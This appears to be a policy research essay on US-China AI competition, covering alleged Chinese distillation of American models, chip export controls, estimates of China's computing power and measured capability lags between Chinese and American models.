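Anthropic says it used network addresses, account data and other technical traces to identify the three laboratories named in its February post. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It says all three campaigns focused on Claude's strongest abilities, which were reasoning as an agent, using tools and writing code. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations more credible, but outsiders cannot check them without the account records.

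In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, adding StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's earlier list. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and puts the amount taken at billions of tokens. That is far less than the trillions used in pretraining but could be enough for later training, since DeepSeek's 800,000 answers for R1 came to only about 4 billion tokens.

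The agencies wrongly list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 a month later, long after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only to train later models. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. They may be right that DeepSeek used other American models for V3, but this list is poor evidence for it.

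In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges by four Chinese companies. SCSP took the figures from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so the total adds no new evidence, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified them.

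### The replies and the accusers' interests

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had partly addressed whether it trained on American models' outputs in 2025, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. DeepSeek said there that V3's pretraining text included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers in the final phase of pretraining.

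Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked for comment on the June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In July China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Neither reply addresses the alleged use of fraudulent accounts, which is the main difference between these campaigns and ordinary distillation.

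The accusers have a lot to gain, because Chinese models compete with theirs at lower prices. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company can defend its lead, which matters to anyone buying those shares. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls, and blaming distillation for China's progress helps it argue that the controls work. Its counts of suspicious requests may still be accurate, but its estimates of how much distillation helped China deserve more skepticism.

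### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

Chinese developers' own writings provide better independent evidence. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that distillation was spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

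In an early example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. They refined and scored this material before using it to train smaller models.

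In a February 2026 paper that comes closer to agent training, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such work. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, so even outdated American models could be useful for training new ones.

Reuters found that the Chinese government, in its documents, encourages distillation in general as a way to spread AI through manufacturing but does not tell companies to distil American models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique to American officials. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

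The review confirms that training on the outputs of American models is common, without relying on the companies that complain about it. But the published examples involve thousands of answers, so they cannot confirm that secret campaigns have collected millions. They also do not show how much worse the leading Chinese models would be without American outputs.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

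A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, takes a middle position, arguing that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

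Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave the most specific estimate. In July 2026 he said the American lead was six to nine months and could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). That would mean distillation had halved the lead. Chhabra did not explain how he reached the longer figure, which nobody can observe directly.

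The timing also makes the effect of distillation hard to judge, because the gap between the best American and Chinese models widened while distillation was allegedly spreading. SCSP's report charts the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. It fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the first campaigns to at least late 2024 and most of the others to 2025. American laboratories may have improved even faster in that period. SCSP cautions that the results cannot separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation.

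A laboratory could settle the question for one model by training two copies of its base model, one with the outputs of American models and one without, and comparing them. No accused company has published such a test. The next best evidence would come from a sudden loss of access to American models, which Chinese developers may have experienced in 2026.

### The delay of GLM-5.5

Z.ai planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, according to two people cited by The Business Times. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The US agencies had accused it of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year, so better safeguards should slow it down.

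The delay is still weak evidence. Only one anonymous person gave this explanation, and only as a partial one. Someone close to a company may also prefer to blame American obstruction rather than the company's own mistakes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and an increase of that size can delay a release for many other reasons. The new rule on rented chips makes the case harder to interpret, because the same person expects the rule to push the release into 2027. By early December the model was only days or weeks late.

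Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Z.ai can make real progress through engineering while it has trouble getting the outputs of American models.

Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The switch suggests that American models' outputs were valuable enough to replace, and that safeguards at two companies do little if a third has a model nearly as good.

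A convincing test would need several laboratories and a longer period. If safeguards are the deciding factor, the Chinese developers that relied most on American outputs should fall further behind than other Chinese developers, especially in agent tasks, and should recover when they find another model whose outputs they can train on.

### What distillation means for chip controls

People who think the controls have failed often cite the small gap between Chinese and American models. Anthropic replies that part of the Chinese progress came from training on the outputs of American models, so a small gap does not prove that Chinese laboratories can manage without chips. This reasoning is sound whether or not Anthropic's numbers are accurate.

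The earlier formula for a follower's delay can include this effect. If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor d, the delay becomes:

T = ln(1 / (s × d)) / ln(g × h)

As before, s is the follower's share of the leader's compute, and g and h are the yearly growth factors for algorithms (here threefold) and for the follower's compute. In the earlier example, where the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and gets no new chips, a d of 2 cuts the delay from 2.1 years to about 1.5. Someone who estimated the follower's compute from that shorter delay, ignoring distillation, would conclude that it had a fifth of the leader's compute and that the controls were half as tight as they are.

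The same formula can be applied roughly to Chhabra's claim. The midpoints of his ranges imply that distillation saved Chinese laboratories 7.5 months, so d = (g × h)^0.625. Distillation is then equivalent to doubling their compute if their chip supply is fixed, and to increasing it more than fivefold if the supply grows fivefold a year. His estimate may be badly wrong, but a saving of even half as many months would matter.

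Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation itself, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This is much less convincing. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges were as long as an average answer in R1's training data, they would total about 800 billion tokens. Training a model of V3's size on them once would take about a week on 758 H100s, the number a Chinese company can rent from one data centre without a licence. The American company's chips do the compute-intensive work of producing the answers. Chip controls limit the base models that Chinese laboratories can train on those answers, and the RL they can do afterwards.

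The two routes can partly replace each other, so closing one makes the other more valuable. Without access to American models, a laboratory has to find successful attempts through its own RL, which takes many more chips. If it loses its chips instead, it gains more from every answer it can get from an American model. Moonshot, which also depends on chips abroad, could lose both routes at once. Chip controls would probably slow Chinese agent training more if American companies also kept their models' outputs from Chinese laboratories, and those safeguards would work better if the laboratories could not easily buy more chips.

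Export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation, Osmonbekov notes, so for now the second barrier depends mainly on the companies. The US agencies advise them to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information and make their answers less useful to suspected distillers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) argues that such efforts will not stop distillation. Resellers mix distillation with ordinary customers' requests and replace accounts as fast as companies close them, and Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model's parameters to the public, so closing accounts cannot prevent its distillation.

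## China's total computing power and how far its models trail

Chinese companies had access to AI chips equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s around the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk, or 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by then. Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones in 2026 range from just over one month to about eight, depending on the tests and the method. A gap of a few months looks small for a country with so little of the world's computing power. Critics of the export controls cite the gap as proof that the controls failed, while supporters think it would be smaller still without them.

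### The four supply routes

ChinaTalk estimated each source of chips separately. The table gives its central estimates and 90 per cent ranges, and how far export rules can limit each source.

| Route | H100e | Range | What a rule can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Stop nearly all new sales, but not the use of chips already delivered |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Raise the cost and risk, and stop part of the trade |
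| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Limit output indirectly, through foreign memory and chipmaking machines |
| Rented chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Stop most large rentals outside the United States, but few small or hidden ones |

The estimate of China's total computing power ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Smuggled and rented chips account for about half of the total and most of the uncertainty. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of the Supermicro charges. The figure for legal purchases is the most certain because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

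More than 80 per cent of the computing power China bought legally came from three chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules: the A800, the H800 and the H20. Stricter thresholds in 2022 and 2023 could have prevented most of those sales. Washington has less influence over Chinese-made chips. Huawei's chips provided about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, and chips from nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, provided the other 200,000.

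### Why published totals differ

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, well below ChinaTalk's figure of 14 per cent. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China. The three figures differ mostly in what they count. The 5 per cent covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese customers bought openly. The 10 per cent comes from customs and production data, so it counts chips by where they went, not by who bought them.

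The next table starts with the narrowest count and adds the missing categories one at a time. Its figures come from ChinaTalk, except for the estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, which comes from Epoch AI.

| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought openly | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 2.02 million | 10% |
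| Plus chips rented abroad | 3.05 million | 15% |

The published totals are consistent with each other, but the match with Epoch AI's 10 per cent is partly luck, because customs officers do not record every smuggled chip and the two counts may cover different periods.

Two other checks support the total. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He arrived at the same figure of about 2.8 million H100e, and the two writers compared notes only after finishing. Both estimates are rough, and ChinaTalk trusts its own only to within a factor of ten. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025. If officials counted operations on 16-bit numbers, that equals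 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If they counted 8-bit operations, it equals half as many.

China's share has probably fallen since. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate 20 million H100e would become about 52 million. In 2026 China can expect about 880,000 H100e from Huawei. It had also bought roughly 100,000 in licensed Nvidia chips by late October, and may have received up to 620,000 through suspicious trade. Together these would bring its total to 4.4 million, or between 8 and 9 per cent of the world's capacity. New rentals and chips from smaller Chinese designers would add to that, but China would have needed 7.3 million to keep its share.

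### How many frontier runs this allows

About 16,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Anthropic gives 10²⁶ operations as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. In theory, 2.8 million H100 equivalents could do 175 training runs of that size at the same time, 35 the size of Grok 4's, or 17 of 10²⁷ operations.

China could not come close to this in practice. Most of its chips are serving users, the H20s are too slow for pretraining, and Huawei's chips lose more time to faults and communication. China's chips come from ten designers and run different software, so they cannot easily work together as one cluster. They also belong to many owners, and smuggled chips often arrive a few hundred at a time. Google alone owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice as many as all Chinese companies own or rent.

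Scattered ownership of chips affects experiments more than final training runs. If the final run takes a fifth of the compute a laboratory uses to develop a model, a laboratory planning a run of 10²⁶ operations needs the equivalent of 80,000 H100s for three months. A few of China's largest technology companies may have that many, but most of its start-ups do not. Beijing, which already tells companies which chips to buy, could change this by pooling chips. Five per cent of China's total, the equivalent of 140,000 H100s, would be enough for one such project. The controls therefore do more to limit how many Chinese laboratories can work near the frontier than what the state could do with a single national programme.

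Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and a foreign data centre. As a reader pointed out, this delay hardly matters for training, because the chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside the data centre. The reader thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

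### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag with its capabilities index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

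A later analysis by Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this roughly compares the two countries. Between January and May 2026, the open models were on average four months behind, or eight points on the index. Under the analysis's more generous rule, an open model has caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

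The same scores can give different lags, depending on which release dates are compared. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had scored 153.5. K2.6 therefore trailed the American frontier by five months if the lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release, and by more than eight months if it is counted from GPT-5's.

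The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on rented Nvidia chips in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, with abilities similar to GPT-5's. CAISI used nine tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

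p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

In DeepSeek's own evaluation, V4-Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's results differ mainly because it used different tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4-Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, which has models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train models for it. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing an American lead, but it chose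 its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

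Other comparisons give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October and called this the lowest on record. Such percentages are a poor measure of how many months Chinese models trail or how much less capable they are. Three days after K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index. K2.6's score was only 5 per cent lower, although American models had passed that score months earlier. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 points from every score, the same difference would be 13 per cent.

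### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and cost 40 per cent less. In Moonshot's published results for 35 tests, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

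In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) noted that Moonshot's list had no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long texts, and little serious mathematics. scaling01 also measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from the company Artificial Analysis. Short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58 per cent of that index, and developers can quickly improve models on these with RL. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for Epoch AI's index from the first results, which put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3 also still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath.

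These figures measure how much earlier American models reached K3's level. scaling01 also estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If past trends continue, one will do so in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This lag is longer than the figures above because American scores have been rising faster than Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese scores have been rising faster, and the same method predicts that China will take the lead in late 2027.

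In government cybersecurity tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 clearly trailed the best American models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI gave K3 a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports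 that Moonshot has since published K3's parameters.

### Long agent tasks

Chinese models do worse on long agent tasks than their scores on public tests suggest. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then a leading open-weight model, was weaker at agentic cybersecurity and software tasks than Anthropic's Opus 4, which was about half a year older. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

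Newer results are more mixed. In one ranking from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests agents on long professional tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 21.4 per cent, close to Grok 4.7 at 22.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 22. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 20.3. None of the American models in that group is the country's strongest, but the ranking shows how fast the best Chinese agents have improved, since K3 scored only 13.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 6.9. Chinese models also differ widely at this kind of work, so a lag measured for one laboratory may not hold for the rest.

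The best-known measure of agents is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is D, the leader's agents can handle tasks longer by a factor of

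2^(L/D)

For a lag of eight months, this gives 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7. METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, so a model eight months behind would have a horizon of about six hours. The table converts the main measurements in the same way.

| Measurement | Lag in months | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models, 2023–2025 average | 7 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 | 2.2 |
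| CAISI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 4.7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 | 2.3–2.8 |

The same lag now means a larger difference in ability than it used to. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, an eight-month lag would mean only a 2.2-fold difference in time horizon.

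The conversion assumes that a lag measured on many kinds of test also holds for long tasks, where Chinese models seem to be further behind. METR's measurements of long tasks are also uncertain, because as of January 2026 it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *louismegatron's Shortform*, a LessWrong post that compared the two countries, used METR's older task set because the January one had no results for Chinese models at the time.

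### What the controls caused

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first rule, so it cannot be used to compare the lag before and after the controls. Since then, changes in the lag have not closely followed changes in the rules. The lag peaked at 14 months in spring 2024, when Chinese laboratories still had the H800s they had bought legally, and was much smaller by the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

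Delays between a rule and its effects may explain some of this. DeepSeek released V3 14 months after the October 2023 rule, but trained it on chips from before the rule. The wider gap during 2025 could therefore be a late result of the 2023 rule, or American laboratories may have improved faster once they began using RL on a large scale. For the same reason, the full effect of the November 2026 rule on rentals will not be clear until well into 2027. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of the combined effects of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

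The delay formula used for DeepSeek offers a rough check on whether a shortage of compute could explain the lag. Pretraining Kimi K3 took an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of 10²⁶. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the follower's compute grows fivefold, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute is about six months behind:

T = ln(4) / ln(3 × 5) ≈ 0.5 years

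That is within the range of most measurements. If the strongest American models used 10²⁷ operations, the formula predicts a lag of more than 16 months, and something else must have helped Chinese laboratories catch up. Either way, the formula does not explain why Chinese laboratories have less compute.

Besides the export controls, the main possible explanation for China's chip shortage is a lack of money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, and they would probably buy fewer chips even in a free market. But lack of money limits start-ups more than ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which have ordered tens of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's weaker chips. The price of smuggled servers is better evidence that the controls matter. These servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, which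 a laboratory would not pay if it could easily do without them. At those prices, a company gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for its money.

American laboratories may also have more skilled researchers and better data, as scaling01 believes, which would produce a lag even if both countries had the same chips. Other factors have narrowed the gap. Followers can concentrate on methods that have already worked, and they can aim their training at well-known tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, and found that American companies were helping to supply training data for Chinese ones. American developers also hold back some of their best models, so the gap between released models is smaller than the real one.

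Estimating the controls' effect properly would require modeling how many chips Chinese laboratories would have bought without the rules, and how much better their models would have been as a result. None of these measurements does that. The closest attempts address narrower questions, such as Anthropic's claim that distillation halved the American lead, and Moonshot's expectation that losing all its overseas chips would at least double the time between its major models. Both come from companies with an interest in the answer, or from people close to those companies.

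The evidence best supports a modest effect from the export controls. Chinese developers regularly name compute as their main constraint, they pay well above the normal price for chips, and the size of their models' lag fits the difference in training compute. The controls therefore probably account for some months of the lag, but are unlikely to account for all of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no sign in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap and said it might be widening. But K3, released a few months later, was closer to the frontier than V4, so one model is not enough to establish a trend.

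### Training one agent and running millions

A laboratory pays for training once, but every extra agent it runs needs more computing power. The number of agents N that a group of chips can run at the same time is roughly

N = C × u / (2 × P × r)

Here C is the chips' top speed in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed they reach, P is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and r is the number of tokens each agent produces per second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token. If each agent produces 50 tokens per second and an H100 reaches 10 per cent of its top speed, one chip can run about 40 agents. The 16,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations could then run about 650,000 copies of V4-Pro. Long tasks would reduce that number because each agent's stored results take up memory.

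A state that can train a capable agent has more than enough chips to run thousands of copies, so chip controls will not stop it from using those agents in a cyberattack. The controls have more effect on uses that need millions of agents, such as automating much of an economy. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and 10 per cent to China, so if both countries ran equally large models, the United States could run about seven times as many agents. A shortage of that size delays China's training by months, but it reduces the number of agents China can run by the same factor for as long as the shortage lasts.

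Extra computing power can also make up for a weaker model. louismegatron calculated that several Chinese models could match the American models of their time on METR's older tasks by trying each task twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts would give it a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as the best American models have in a single attempt. Repetition can make up for a low success rate only if the attempts are independent, someone can recognize a success, and failures do no harm. The simulated network had no defenders, but a real company might notice the first failed attack and block the rest. Repeated attempts also take more computing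 power. If Chinese agents needed two attempts at every task that American agents completed in one, the American advantage in completed tasks would rise from seven times to 14 times.

China is better equipped to run agents than its total in H100e suggests, because that unit leaves out the H20s' fast memory. Counting the H20s by memory bandwidth instead would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.4 million. However, as scaling01 points out, American companies' newer chips can run more copies of a model and run each one faster.

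The shortage would be most serious for a Chinese laboratory that wanted agents to do its AI research. It would need chips to run the agents and more chips to run the experiments they designed, while its American competitors could do both on a much larger scale.

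## Whether the controls exclude the less careful states

Delaying China by some months makes the world safer only if developers in China and the other excluded states would be less careful with powerful agents than developers who can still buy the chips. The US government sorts countries mainly by arms embargoes and by the risk that buyers there will pass chips on, not by how careful their AI developers are.

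### How the rules sort countries

The strictest controls apply to Country Group D:5, which contains China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and Somalia, which have no large AI developers. Since October 2023 exporters have also needed licences for countries on two related lists, D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (missile technology concerns). Five more countries joined them in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion.

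In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it fears that advanced AI could be used for cyber-espionage, disruption of computer networks, theft of algorithms, disinformation and the development of better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. A hostile government would do all of these on purpose. But even a laboratory in a friendly country can lose control of an agent by accident.

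Washington came closest to making access depend on a buyer's conduct with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to give the most advanced chips and models to countries and companies willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". It divided the world into three tiers:

- **18 allies and partners**, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips without a licence. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips on, or rent them to anyone outside the group to train the most advanced closed models.
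- **Most other countries** could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences up to that amount and refuse them afterwards.
- **Macau and the D:5 countries** faced a presumption of denial for any quantity.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the exceptions. A middle-tier government could double its allowance by giving Washington national security assurances. Each buyer in that tier could get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Approved companies from allied countries could build data centres almost anywhere outside the lowest tier, but could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American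 companies with the same approval had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models suggest the rule would have covered few of them.

The "mitigations" dealt with theft and diversion. Companies had to guard their data centres, store model parameters securely and account for their chips. Hogan Lovells mentions no requirement to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to supervise agents. A laboratory in Belgium would have had better access to chips than one in India, regardless of how careful either was.

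BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026, noting that nobody had ever enforced it. By then the US had begun arranging large sales to some middle-tier countries with each government separately.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the main examples. In May 2025 the Trump administration and the Emirates agreed on a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to draw 5 gigawatts. Press reports at the time said the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized much smaller first sales of up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, the Emirati company G42 and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

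Each allotment can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 88,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over two weeks. Each company's allotment has more than two and a half times the TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed its whole country until 2027.

The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. American officials had worried mainly about G42's links to China, and the company had earlier agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. The conditions protect the chips from diversion but do not restrict what kind of agents G42 or Humain trains with them.

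Both countries are on the D:4 list, so further sales still need licences. The approvals set upper limits and do not show how many chips have arrived. War has also made the region a riskier place to build. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that the conflict in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it doubted that this would derail data centre construction worldwide.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

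Epoch AI's customs data put an upper limit on how much AI computing power the other embargoed states can have. Only about 18 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went outside the United States and China, and most of that is in Europe, the Gulf and the richer parts of Asia.

A state with 200 smuggled H100s, the order size one dealer described, would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speed DeepSeek measured for V3. With 1,000 chips, it could pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash in about eleven weeks. None of these three states can train a frontier model from scratch with so few chips.

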